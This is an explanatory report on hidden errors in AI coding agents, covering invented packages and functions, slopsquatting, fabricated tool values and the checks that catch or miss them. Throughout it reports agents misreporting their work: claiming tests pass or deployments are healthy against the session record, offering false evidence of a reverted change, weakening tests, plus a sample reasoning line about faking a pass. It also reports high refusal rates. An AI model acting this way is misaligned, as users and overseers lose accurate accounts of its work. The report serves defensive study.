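# Hidden errors in agentic coding systems: how invented code, tool results and test claims reach production

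## What counts as a hidden error, and which checks should catch it?

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read and edit files, run commands and use the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. These agents change working software and then report what they did to their users. Both the software and the report can contain errors, such as a call to a function that the library lacks or a figure that no database returned. Many of these errors show up at once, as a crash or a failed build. A hidden error triggers no alarm in the checks it goes through, so people accept the work as correct.

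Many people worry that hallucination, familiar from chatbots that invent facts and citations, is spreading to coding and agent use, where it is harder to notice. Whether they are right depends partly on what agents get wrong and partly on what checks their output goes through before it reaches the software's users.

### One task, from request to deployment

Anthropic's developer documentation gives a small example of the loop. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model only produces text, so it cannot open the file or run anything itself. Some of that text may be a tool call, a structured request that outside software (the "harness") executes. The model first requests the command `npm test`. The harness runs it and adds the tool result, which shows three failures, to the model's context (the text it works from at the next step). The model then requests the contents of `auth.ts`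 and its test file, then an edit, then another test run, in which all three tests pass. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call, saying that it has fixed the bug and that the tests pass.

Codex works the same way, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026). The harness appends each tool call and its output to the prompt, marking both with the same identifier, and a single turn can contain hundreds of calls. The harness treats the closing message as the end of the work.

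That closing message is the work report, the agent's account to its user of what it changed, checked and achieved. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the program also writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine, which is the session record. The harness writes the record as events happen, whereas the model writes the report afterwards, and nothing in the basic loop compares the two. In long sessions the harness also replaces older messages with a summary to save space, so the model may be writing its report from a summary of the tool results. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says that a simple session ends when the model judges that it has finished or needs more context, so no outside test decides when to stop.

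In a team project, the agent or the developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main code. This triggers continuous integration, a service that automatically builds the software and runs its tests. A person or another model then reviews the change, someone merges it, and the team deploys the new version to production, where customers use it.

### Hallucination, bug, fabrication, overclaim, deception

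In code, a hallucination is output that looks plausible but conflicts with the facts of a library, tool or project. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) defines those facts as the libraries and programming interfaces that exist, plus any context the user supplied. Under this definition, hallucinations include nonexistent libraries and functions, invented parameters, and data types that the library does not accept. Syntax errors are excluded because they are more like grammatical mistakes than false statements.

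```python
model = np.linear_regression(X, y)  # hallucination: NumPy has no such function
last_three = items[-2:]             # logic bug: real syntax, but it returns two items
```

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) offer a practical way to tell these apart by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the code while keeping the functions, libraries and claims it relies on. The debugger could fix the list slice by changing a number, but it would have to remove the call to `np.linear_regression` because that function doesn't exist.

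Researchers disagree about what counts as a code hallucination. The NumPy example comes from Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, whose definition requires fabricated or unsupported elements. Yet their categories also include a bubble sort where the user wanted a merge sort, and a slow algorithm where speed mattered. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), a case study from the car industry, finds no universally accepted taxonomy and describes one scheme that includes missing brackets and poorly structured code. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) summarises other schemes, which classify hallucinations by conflict with the user's intent or by what happens when the program runs. A study that counts every unmet requirement will therefore find far more hallucination than one that counts only invented names, even in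 the same code.

Two kinds of case are hard to classify even under the narrow definition. The first is a real function used for the wrong purpose. Dasu and colleagues call this an error if the function could meet the requirement on some reading, and a hallucination if the code relies on behaviour the function does not have. The second is a vague request. Miranda-Pena and colleagues traced the causes of apparent hallucinations by hand, and in two of their three benchmarks they attributed about a third of the sample to ambiguous prompts. For example, a model might write code for a table when the benchmark's hidden test supplies an array. It is hard to say that this code conflicts with the facts, because nobody had specified the input type.

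Fabrication means asserting a specific value, action or result that the agent's tools never returned or that never took place. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, give the example of an agent that looks up a bank balance and receives this:

```
{"status":"ok","data":{"value":#Zx!!}}
```

If a tool asked for a balance returns `#Zx!!` and marks the result as a success, an agent that answers "The current balance is $4,182.30" has fabricated the figure. The tool's failure is unsignalled because of the success status, whereas a timeout returned with an error status would be a signalled failure. Sethi and colleagues use "fabricated" somewhat more broadly, to include an agent that reports `#Zx!!` as the balance, even though the tool did return those characters.

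An overclaim is a statement in a work report that the session record contradicts. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pushed a fix and reported production as "deployed and healthy". The log did contain a healthy result, but it was for an older commit (a saved version of the code), and later checks found that the new build had not started. A claim that the record merely fails to support is not an overclaim. In another of the paper's cases, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to the lines containing "Checked", saw that 236 files had been checked, and reported "All clean". The filtered output neither supported nor contradicted this claim, because it showed only that a check had run. A later run found a formatting error. Yang and colleagues count both cases as unfaithful reporting, a broader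 category than overclaiming.

Deliberate deception requires something more, a claim about intent. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines it for language models as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. A log entry that bore on this might look like the following invented line from an agent's reasoning:

```
two tests still fail; report a pass so the user accepts the change
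```

A false report alone does not establish intent to deceive. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the same false sentence can come from training habits or from the pursuit of a goal. To call it strategic, they ask for evidence that the model had an objective, represented that misleading someone would serve it, and chose to mislead on that basis. Researchers can look for this evidence by varying the incentives or inspecting the model's reasoning, though stated reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, which makes intent harder to attribute to models than to people or animals.

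Studies also use different definitions of deception. Shi and colleagues define it by its effect, so they count hallucination as a "behavioral" form of it. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) label an unsupported claim of completion "deception" and forged evidence "fabrication", but they use both words for observable patterns, without making claims about intent. In one of their cases, an agent reported that it had reverted a forbidden change and offered a clean comparison of the files as proof, but the change was still there. The report was false under any definition, and a developer has to catch it whether or not the agent lied.

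### The checks in order

Dasu and colleagues sort hallucinations by the earliest stage of the toolchain that would catch them. Some do not parse as code. Others parse but install, import or call something that does not exist. The rest compile and run, and are false only in a comment, a name or the accompanying explanation. This last group made up 43% of the hallucinations in their test of 17 open-weight models. The test consisted largely of impossible requests, so ordinary work may produce a different mix.

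An invented example helps in comparing the stages. Suppose the fix to `auth.ts` also sets how long a login lasts:

```ts
createSession(user, { expiresIn: 3600000 })
```

The agent wrote the login duration in milliseconds, but the library counts in seconds, so a login that should end after an hour lasts almost 42 days.

A compiler translates the program before it runs and rejects names it cannot resolve and, in a typed language, values of the wrong type. An interpreter such as Python's reports a missing function only when it reaches the line that calls it, so an invented call in a rarely used branch can go unnoticed for months. Both accept a wrong value such as 3600000 because it is a valid number.

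**Static analysis** tools inspect code without running it, so they can check branches that no run has reached. What they catch depends on how fully the library is described. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that two Python type checkers accepted a list of pairs as input to NumPy's `random.choice`, which requires a one-dimensional array, because the description left the type open. They also manually reviewed failures by older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, and estimated that static methods could catch at most 48.5% to 77% of library hallucinations, depending on the benchmark. If a library describes `expiresIn` only as a number, a static tool can't detect that a given number is wrong.

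A test runs the code on chosen inputs in a particular setting and compares the outcome with an expected one. It can detect wrong behaviour from any cause, but only for those inputs and in that setting. Yang and colleagues report a plugin that started in 19 milliseconds against a mock client, a stand-in for the real service, and then hung when the user tried it for real. In the login example, a test that replaces the library with a mock and checks that the mock received 3600000 will pass.

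**Continuous integration** builds the code on a clean machine, which exposes a file or package that existed only where the agent worked. Otherwise it mostly reruns the tests it receives, including any that the agent has weakened. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, the software-security organisation, recommends rules that flag deleted tests and reduced numbers of assertions. Continuous integration also checks only the code that reaches it. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the requested pull request tracked.

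**The work report** can direct attention to what changed, and a reader who has the session record can check it line by line. On its own, the report provides no independent evidence. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) lists inaccurate progress reports among seven recurring forms of misalignment in real sessions, and Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the reports they sampled. In the login example, the report may be entirely accurate, since the tests did pass.

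**Human review.** A reviewer can judge whether the change is what anyone wanted, which no earlier stage can settle. But reviewers who focus on the requested change miss edits elsewhere, which OWASP calls the most common review failure in agentic coding. Review may also now happen later. Claude Code's manual mode asks before file edits and shell commands, but in its automatic mode, the default for interactive sessions in recent versions, a classifier screens most actions and a person may not look until the change is finished. To catch the wrong expiry, a reviewer would have to know the library's unit or look it up.

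**Monitoring in production.** Monitoring detects crashes, slow responses and anything else the team has chosen to measure. It can miss logins that last too long, because they cause no crash and few complaints. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that set up an oversized cloud database for a small development dataset. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30.

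### How many errors escape

The checks work in series, so the value of each depends on how many errors it catches that earlier checks missed. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 errors. Running the code catches 70, and tests catch 18 of the remaining 30. If review catches half of the 12 still left, 6 errors escape, but if review misses the same errors as the tests, all 12 escape.

| | Review catches half of the remainder | Review misses what tests miss |
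|---|---|---|
| Errors at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Left after running the code | 30 | 30 |
| Left after tests | 12 | 12 |
| Left after review | 6 | 12 |

A check's success rate on its own does not show what the check adds at the end of a series. Given all 30 errors that survived running, the reviewer in the right-hand column would find 18, or 60%, but these are the same 18 that the tests catch, so the review adds nothing. A reviewer who finds only 15 of the 30 could catch all 12 errors that the tests missed, or none of them if all 15 are among the 18 that the tests caught.

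Checks that rest on the same assumption will all miss an error in it. OWASP warns that a passing test suite from the agent that wrote the code provides no independent assurance. In the login example, the agent's mistake about the unit is in both the code and the test. Continuous integration runs the same test again, and a reviewer who relies on the passing result misses the mistake too. More tests of the same design would not help, but a test that creates a session with the real library, moves the clock forward two hours and tries to use the session would fail.

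## How often do models name software packages that do not exist?

An invented package name should be one of the easiest errors to catch. Packages are bundles of reusable code that developers download mostly from public registries, chiefly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When an agent runs `pip install` or `npm install`, the installer looks up the exact name in the registry. If no package has that name, the installation fails and the agent gets the error as its tool result, so it can try something else.

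This safeguard disappears once somebody registers the name. Eriksen, in *npx Confusion*, describes following the documentation of a database tool, which told him to run a package through `npx`, a command that downloads an npm package and runs it. Nobody had ever published that package, so he got an error. If a stranger had registered the name, the same command would have produced an ordinary install prompt, as in this example with a placeholder name:

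```
$ npx example-tool        # nobody has registered the name
npm ERR! code E404

$ npx example-tool        # somebody has registered it
Need to install the following packages:
example-tool@1.0.0
Ok to proceed? (y)
```

Nothing in the prompt distinguishes the intended tool from malware, and `pip install` doesn't ask for confirmation. Anyone with an email address can register an unused name for free, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). An attacker can therefore find out which names language models tend to invent and publish malicious packages under them. This is called slopsquatting, after "typosquatting", which relies on human typing errors. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) says Seth Larson of the Python Software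 Foundation coined the word in April 2025. *Slopsquatting*, Park's report for the security company Trend Micro, also credits Larson, but *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) credits the researchers who first measured the problem at scale.

### Rates in single answers

Spracklen and colleagues presented a study of invented package names at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. According to Churilov, they generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The researchers found 205,474 distinct invented names, 81% of which were each produced by only one model.

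In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers, one from each model for each prompt. About half of the prompts are programming questions from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. In November 2026, he published corrected results based on looking up the package names in the live registries.

| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Answers with at least one invented name | Answers that were refusals or had no usable code |
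|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The two rates have different denominators. Suppose 100 answers name 75 packages, and three of those packages do not exist, two of them in the same answer. The rate per mention is 4%, but the rate per answer (Churilov's "generation" rate) is only 2%. Many real answers name no package, which lowers only the rate per answer. Refusals have the same effect, which is why GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention and the lowest rate per answer. Without its refusals, about 3.1% of its answers contain an invented name. The rate per mention is comparable to Spracklen and colleagues' figures, while the rate per answer is closer to what a developer experiences.

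Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, from 4.62% to 6.10% of mentions. He had compared the names with package lists from 2025, so packages that appeared later counted as invented. He had also treated the names in Python import statements as package names, but the two often differ. For example, the correct import statement for the package `opencv-python` is `import cv2`.

For the November version, he queried each registry in two ways, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and checked whether each package already existed when the model named it. These checks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's count of mentions of invented packages from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 mentions he removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 referred to packages that already existed, and 44 were names no registry would accept.

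Churilov's table of import names covers only about 1,157 common cases, so he probably still counts some correct imports as invented. He may also miss some invented names, because he did not extract names from the install commands of some other tools, such as yarn and poetry. The prompts have been public since January 2025, and models trained on them may do better than they would on new questions.

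The rate depends heavily on the prompts. In Churilov's data, about 5% of package mentions were invented when a language model wrote the prompts, compared with 2% to 3% for the Stack Overflow questions. Hillah and colleagues found no invented packages on ordinary tasks. They gave six models 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of Python exercises that mostly call for well-known libraries. Every import in the resulting 1,134 programs matched a real package, after accounting for import names that differ from package names.

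One of the six models was CodeLlama, a small open model. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a rate of 26.28% for a CodeLlama model in other tests, so the zero rate here is probably due more to the easier tasks than to any improvement in the models.

Hillah and colleagues also wrote 100 prompts about obscure or nonexistent libraries. Of the 600 programs that models wrote in response, 244 imported a package that did not exist. Some of these prompts told the model to use a nonexistent library by name, so the error was partly the user's, and the model went along with it. The contrast with BigCodeBench suggests that developers who work with popular libraries will rarely encounter an invented package, and that the risk is mostly in requests for something unusual or very new.

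### How many invented names become dangerous

An attacker needs a name that models produce repeatedly. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Just over half differ by a single character from the name of a real package. Attackers cannot register all of these names, because four are in a section of npm that belongs to an organisation, where outsiders cannot publish, and PyPI has rules that block some names. Churilov sent an earlier, longer version of the list to PyPI's security team and to the security company Socket, and they judged that an outsider could register 41 of the PyPI names and 12 of the npm names.

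Churilov's repository then exposed the list by mistake from 30 April to 7 November 2026, and he used the accident to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. During that time, people registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. In the main comparison, which matched names by length and by how often models produced them, people registered 0 of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones.

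Publication therefore had no detectable effect, but with groups this size the test could reliably have detected only a jump from 1% to about 10%. The archived copy of the list also had 20 downloads, so few attackers may have seen it.

One of the 25 registered names belonged to a package containing malware, which npm removed, and two belonged to empty packages. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders register such names, as do attackers.

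Churilov also found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. He calls these names natural targets for slopsquatting, but this seems too strong for 13 of them, because npm has put its own placeholder packages under those names. Socket's review treated one such placeholder as impossible to exploit. A malware record also doesn't show that anybody chose the name because models invent it. The records come from OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, and some of its entries are packages made by researchers looking for bug bounties. According to the security show OpenSourceMalware, these researchers' packages accounted for 25% to 41% of the malicious packages added between October 2024 and January 2025.

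Across Churilov's five models, about 4.4% of package mentions were invented, and people registered about 1.1% of the invented names within six months. If models mention the registered names as often as the other invented names, roughly one package mention in 2,000 is an invented name that somebody registered within six months. Only one of the 25 registrations is known to have been malicious, so the danger in any single answer is very small.

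Even rare invented names can be useful to an attacker, because registering a package is free and one package can catch many users. The 104 shared names came up an average of 26 times each in nearly 200,000 answers. That rate would be negligible for one developer, but it could give an attacker a steady supply of victims if millions of people ask similar questions.

### Agents that can look names up

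The models Churilov tested had no tools. A coding agent can search the registry before choosing a package, and it gets an error if it tries to install one that does not exist. These checks should remove many invented names before anyone else sees them. They don't help against a slopsquatted package, because it exists and installs without error.

Few researchers have tested agents on package names directly. Park gave 100 web-development tasks to 11 models, then picked the ten on which they had invented the most packages. He ran those ten by hand in three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, and a version of Cursor that he had connected to live web search and up-to-date documentation. Claude Code and Codex invented roughly half as many names as the plain models, and Cursor invented fewer still, but all three invented some. The test covered only ten tasks and used models from 2025. The selection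 also favours the agents, because the plain models did badly on those tasks partly by chance, and almost any second system would look better on them.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar problem with GitHub repositories instead of packages, where the agent has to supply an exact identifier that the user left incomplete. Cursor's command-line agent named the right repository in 93.4% of the runs where it searched the web first and 0.9% of the runs where it did not. It skipped the search in 32% of runs. The repositories were mostly too new for the models to have learned about in training, so these numbers describe a hard case.

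Web search can also fail to catch an invented name because it can return relevant pages even when nothing by that name exists. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skills That Don't Exist*, asked eight agent set-ups to recommend skills, which are files of instructions that teach an agent a particular task and that users download from dedicated registries. All eight had web search, but on average 36.9% of the distinct names they recommended did not exist. One example was `file-system-operations`. A web search for that phrase finds many relevant pages, but none of them shows that anybody has published a skill under that name.

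This figure is not comparable with Churilov's, because Yuan and colleagues counted each distinct name only once and skill registries are so new that they were absent from most of the models' training data. Agents also often declined to answer, and Claude Code recommended nothing for 90.9% of the prompts.

In everyday work, agents rarely need to choose a new package. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests opened by coding agents in public projects. The agent's code imported a library in 29.5% of them, but only 1.3% added a package that the project did not already list. The share adding a new package was 2.8% for Python and 0.1% for TypeScript and JavaScript. Twist and Zhang did not check whether the added packages existed, and their count omits packages that an agent installed while working but left out of the pull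 request. Still, the low share means that a rate per package mention, taken from prompts that ask for new code, greatly overstates how often an agent's change to an existing project will introduce an invented package.

### An invented name in 237 repositories

Agents can also pick up an invented name from their instructions. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026), by a researcher at the security company Aikido, traces the origin of one such name, `react-codeshift`, which looks like a blend of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. It first appeared on 17 October 2025, when a developer added 47 skills written by a language model to a public repository, apparently without review. At least two of the skills told agents to run `npx react-codeshift`.

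Other people copied the repository, about 100 of them without moving the file. One user pasted the skill into more than 30 projects. By January 2026 the command was in 237 repositories, including one with a Japanese translation. No package of that name existed until Eriksen registered the name on 14 January and published an empty package.

`react-codeshift` had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for a new package because automated scanners and mirror sites fetch everything. Such downloads usually stop after that, but the package continued to get between one and four a day over the five days Eriksen reports. He concludes that agents were following the instructions. That is plausible, but download counts do not identify who is downloading, and a few people running the command by hand would produce the same counts. Nobody was harmed, and none of the 237 repositories was a major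 project. Nearly all the copies go back to a single unreviewed commit.

The case matters because the usual measurements would miss it. A model invented the name once and the name then spread through copying, so an agent that never invents packages could still have run the command. Eriksen points out that people tend to check instruction files less closely than code, even though agents execute the commands in them.

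### Existence checks and their limits

The simplest defence is to look up every package name in the registry and reject those that are missing. This check is easy to run and catches every name that nobody has registered. It has to account for import names that differ from package names, or it will reject correct code such as `import cv2`. It will not catch a malicious package that someone has registered under an invented name, because that package exists.

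Raj and Sahu tried to measure how often this happens with small models that developers can run on their own machines. Their detector flagged 179 package names as suspect, and half of these were already on PyPI, so an existence check would have accepted them. It flagged the ones on PyPI because of their metadata, such as a lack of listed maintainers, and Raj and Sahu do not show that any of them was malicious. The most frequently flagged name was `pil`, with 36 flags. Programs correctly write `import PIL` to use the image library Pillow, so many of these flags may be false alarms of the kind that Churilov removed from his own data. The result supports the point that existence checks can miss bad packages, but it is weak evidence of how often they do.

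Metadata can at least help a reviewer decide which packages to check. Hillah and colleagues' detector considers how recently a package was registered, how many versions it has and whether it names an author. It flagged two new packages with no named author that had passed an existence check. The detector put the probability of a problem at only about 30%, since many legitimate new projects look the same. A team could reasonably use such a score to request a human check, but not to block the installation.

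Asking a model whether a name is real works badly. When Yuan and colleagues asked each of seven models to tell real skills from ones it had invented, balanced accuracy was 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the model real names to choose from worked much better. When the prompt included ten matching registry entries and an instruction to recommend nothing else, the average share of invented skills across four open models fell from 40.8% to 3.2%. Most of the recommended skills then existed, but even the best system recommended the correct one only about one time in six.

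PackMonitor, built by Liu and colleagues, prevents a language model from writing an install command for any package outside a fixed list. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it scores every token it could write next. Once the model begins an install command, PackMonitor rules out any token that could not lead to a name on the list. If the list contained only `requests` and `requests-oauthlib`, then after `pip install requests-` the model could continue only with `oauthlib`. The model can end the name only when it matches an entry on the list. To make this fast enough for the more than 700,000 packages on PyPI, the system compiles the list in advance into a structure that shows which continuations remain possible.

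Liu and colleagues tested a method that restricts the package names a model can write in install commands to those on a list. They report that invented names therefore fell to zero on all five models tested, and that each answer took 0.05 to 0.3 seconds longer. The method doesn't cover import statements, so invented names can still appear there. It also requires control over how the model selects tokens, which developers who use a commercial model over the internet generally lack.

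The guarantee is only that the package exists. A model that would have invented a name must now write a real one, which may be the wrong package, and an installation that would have failed with a visible error then succeeds. If the list is a copy of the whole registry, it also includes any malicious packages the registry contained when it was copied. A team can avoid this by supplying a shorter list of packages it has already vetted, but then the agent cannot install anything new until a person approves it.

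## Which invented or misused functions survive running the code?

Agents rarely add a new package, but they call functions on almost every line, so they have many more chances to get a function wrong than a package. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that developers who lose faith in a model because it invented a method are overreacting, since the method causes an error as soon as the code runs. The developer can then fix it or paste the error back to the model, and a coding agent that runs its own code does this without help. Running code gives no such check on false statements in an essay, so a reader must check those facts by hand.

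Willison, a software developer, limits this argument to references that do not exist. He thinks the real danger is mistakes that no compiler or interpreter catches, and he tells developers to run everything and see it work for themselves.

Running the code eliminates an invented name only if the line containing it runs, the name causes an error, the error reaches the developer or the agent, and the repair produces correct code. This often happens. In *AI-Generated Code Issues*, Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which the coding assistant Copilot updated a script to download a newer version of the OpenSSL library and invented the checksum, a long number that identifies the correct file. The script would have downloaded the right file and then rejected it because the checksum did not match. The developer noticed and put in the real value.

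### Code that never runs

```python
def refund(order):
    if order.currency == "JPY":
        return gateway.refund_whole_units(order.id)  # no such method
    return gateway.refund(order.id, order.amount)
```

In this hypothetical example, Python reaches the missing method only if an order is in yen. If no test refunds such an order, the error first appears when a customer in Japan asks for a refund. Willison similarly writes that almost every time he has assumed a rarely used branch worked, he has regretted it.

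Invented functions are especially likely to go unnoticed in error-handling code, since it runs only when something else goes wrong. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) describes a Java example in which a model had to write code that throws an exception when a web request fails. The model put the check in the right place and called the right constructor, but it used a constant and two methods that the project did not define, so the Java compiler rejected the code. In Python, the same mistake could have gone unnoticed until a request failed.

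Static analysis can check branches that don't execute when the code runs. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested static analysis tools on Python programs that six models wrote for three sets of exercises. Between 8.1% and 40% of the responses used a library feature that did not exist. The tools flagged 14% to 85% of these, depending on the model, the exercises and the tool.

The top of that range is too high because a tool sometimes flags a faulty program for an unrelated reason. The table therefore shows the researchers' hand-checked results for the type checkers Mypy and Pyright combined, alongside the upper limits for static analysis mentioned earlier.

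| Exercises | Faulty programs flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

Many of the misses come from Python's flexible types. Selecting one column of a data table gives a different type of object from selecting two, and a tool that cannot infer the type cannot check which methods the object has. False alarms are also common. When Pyright checked Claude 3's answers to BigCodeBench, only 32% of the programs it flagged had an error.

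All the hallucinations in this study came from programs that crashed with one of four kinds of Python error, so running the code had already exposed them. The study shows how many such errors a tool can find without running the code, which is useful for untested branches, but it does not measure the errors that survive a run.

Checking names against a library's documentation works better where types are explicit. In *Hallucination Inspector*, Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026) asked two open models to replace outdated calls in 51 pieces of Android code. Their tool looked up every class, constant and method in the official documentation. It found 73% of one model's hallucinations and 90% of the other's, with no false alarms. A language model given the same job found 67% and 56% respectively, with many false alarms.

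But the documentation check misses errors in which a model misuses a name that exists. One model produced 32 faulty replacements, 26 of which contained an invented name. The other produced 36, and only 21 of those contained one. The remaining 21 faulty replacements, 6 from the first model and 15 from the second, used only real names.

### Options that the library ignores

Even when the line runs, an invented name may not cause an error. Here is an example in JavaScript:

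```js
const res = await fetch(url, { timeout: 5000 });  // fetch has no timeout option
```

`fetch` has no `timeout` option and ignores options it does not recognise, so this request waits for as long as the server takes instead of giving up after five seconds. The line looks right because other JavaScript libraries do have a `timeout` option, and it works in any test where the server responds quickly.

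Whether an invented option fails depends on how strictly the library checks its input. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-4o mini called a real function in SciPy, a scientific library, with the option `rule='genz-malek'`. SciPy has no rule of that name, so the program failed. Python functions normally reject unknown parameters too, but some accept any extra named parameter and ignore it. Many programs also ignore unknown keys in a configuration file.

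Static analysis can catch ignored options that running the code doesn't reveal. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types, lists the options `fetch` permits, so its compiler rejects the `timeout` line before anyone runs it. Plain JavaScript has no such check, and studies that count crashes will miss ignored options.

### Failures that the program hides

```python
def save_order(order):
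    try:
        db.insert_order(order)  # no such method
    except Exception:
        log.warning("could not save order")
    return {"status": "ok"}
```

In this example, the invented method causes an error, but the error handler catches it, writes a line to a log, and lets the function report success even though the order is lost. Programmers write handlers like this to cope with problems such as dropped connections, but `except Exception` catches nearly every kind of error, including those caused by invented methods. An agent that runs this code gets back "ok" rather than an error it could correct.

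DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five coding tools, including Claude, Cursor and Replit, and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. One is poor error handling, where the agent does just enough to keep the application from crashing, without informing the user. In one journal application, a button was supposed to summarize the day's entry. When the request failed, the code wrote the error to the browser's developer console, which few users ever open, and the screen kept showing "Generating…".

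The group found the problem in several tools when it tested them in November 2025, but it did not report how often each pattern occurred.

A hidden failure may come to light later, in another part of the system. *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (2025), a study of models that build machine-learning software for small devices, found generated scripts that processed a dataset, printed a success message and never saved the result. Some also reported where the file had supposedly been saved. The system moved on to the next step, which crashed because the file did not exist, so the error pointed to the wrong script.

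Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, tried to measure whether AI-written code hides failures more often than human code. He wrote a scanner with 15 checks for patterns such as swallowed errors and success messages after a failed operation, then ran it on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people. It found 0.435 serious problems per file in the AI code and 0.242 in the human code, a ratio of 1.8. An earlier comparison of 600 files gave a ratio of 1.32.

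The direction of the result is plausible, but it comes from one author's scanner, and nobody confirmed that each match was a real fault. Parris acknowledges that some code should continue after an error. For instance, a shop's website should still load if its recommendations fail. The scanner also counts problems other than error handling, such as thin tests for failure cases, so the ratio doesn't measure swallowed errors alone.

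A worse variant replaces the missing result with something that looks real. Columbia DAPLab saw this in a journal application too. The agent had used a placeholder instead of asking for a real API key, the password that gives a program access to an outside service. Every request therefore failed, and the user saw a stock sentence in place of the summary. The code might have looked roughly like this:

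```js
try {
  return await summarise(entry, "YOUR_API_KEY");  // placeholder, so this always fails
} catch {
  return "Today was a good day...";
}
```

A developer who clicks the button once sees a believable summary. The fake output is now part of the program and no longer depends on the model, unlike a value that an agent makes up in its own answer after a tool fails. Testing two very different journal entries would expose it, because both would get the same summary. Disconnecting the network would also expose it, because a program that really used the network should then show an error.

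### Repairs that only remove the error

Willison also relies on the model to correct itself once it receives the error. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested a similar approach. They asked another model, o3-mini, to fix faulty programs, then counted how many ran and how many gave correct answers.

After the repair, 85.3% of GPT-4's programs on DS-1000 ran, up from 76.8%, but only 49.3% gave correct answers, up from 47.7%. Most of the programs that no longer crashed gave wrong answers instead, so a developer who judged them by the absence of errors would have been better off with the crash.

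This did not happen on ODEX, where the same repair raised the share of programs that ran by 10.5 points and the share that were correct by 8 points. The models are also old, and a current agent can make many attempts and run tests between them. Still, the DS-1000 result shows why getting a program to run is weak evidence that a repair worked.

Sometimes the model cannot remove the error. Tufano and colleagues describe a conversation in which ChatGPT called a method that did not exist for that type of object. When the developer reported the error, the model suggested several fixes that failed. After a few rounds, it returned to a solution with the original problem. The error was not hidden, because the type checker rejected the code.

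### Real functions that do the wrong thing

```python
keyboard.is_pressed(20)                      # meant: Caps Lock; detects: T
requests.get(url, data={"status": "open"})   # sends the filter in the wrong place
```

Both of these lines use real functions and run without an error. The first comes from a conversation in Tufano and colleagues' collection. The number 20 means Caps Lock in one of Windows' numbering systems, but the `keyboard` library uses another, where it means the letter T. The second line adapts an example from Gao and colleagues. The `data` parameter puts the filter in the body of the request, but servers usually read filters from the web address. A server that ignores the body may return every record instead of only the open ones.

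In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) compared how often models choose a real but wrong function with how often they invent one. They took code from public projects that use the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, removed a function call, and asked 13 models to fill it in. The prompt described what the missing function does and stated the library version. The researchers then checked each answer against a record of which functions existed in each version.

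The table gives results for two of the newer models, on functions that the libraries had added, changed or removed over the years.

| Model and library | Original function | Another real function | Nonexistent function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, PyTorch | 90.4% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.5, NumPy | 84.5% | 13.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.5, SciPy | 89.8% | 8.4% | 0.5% |
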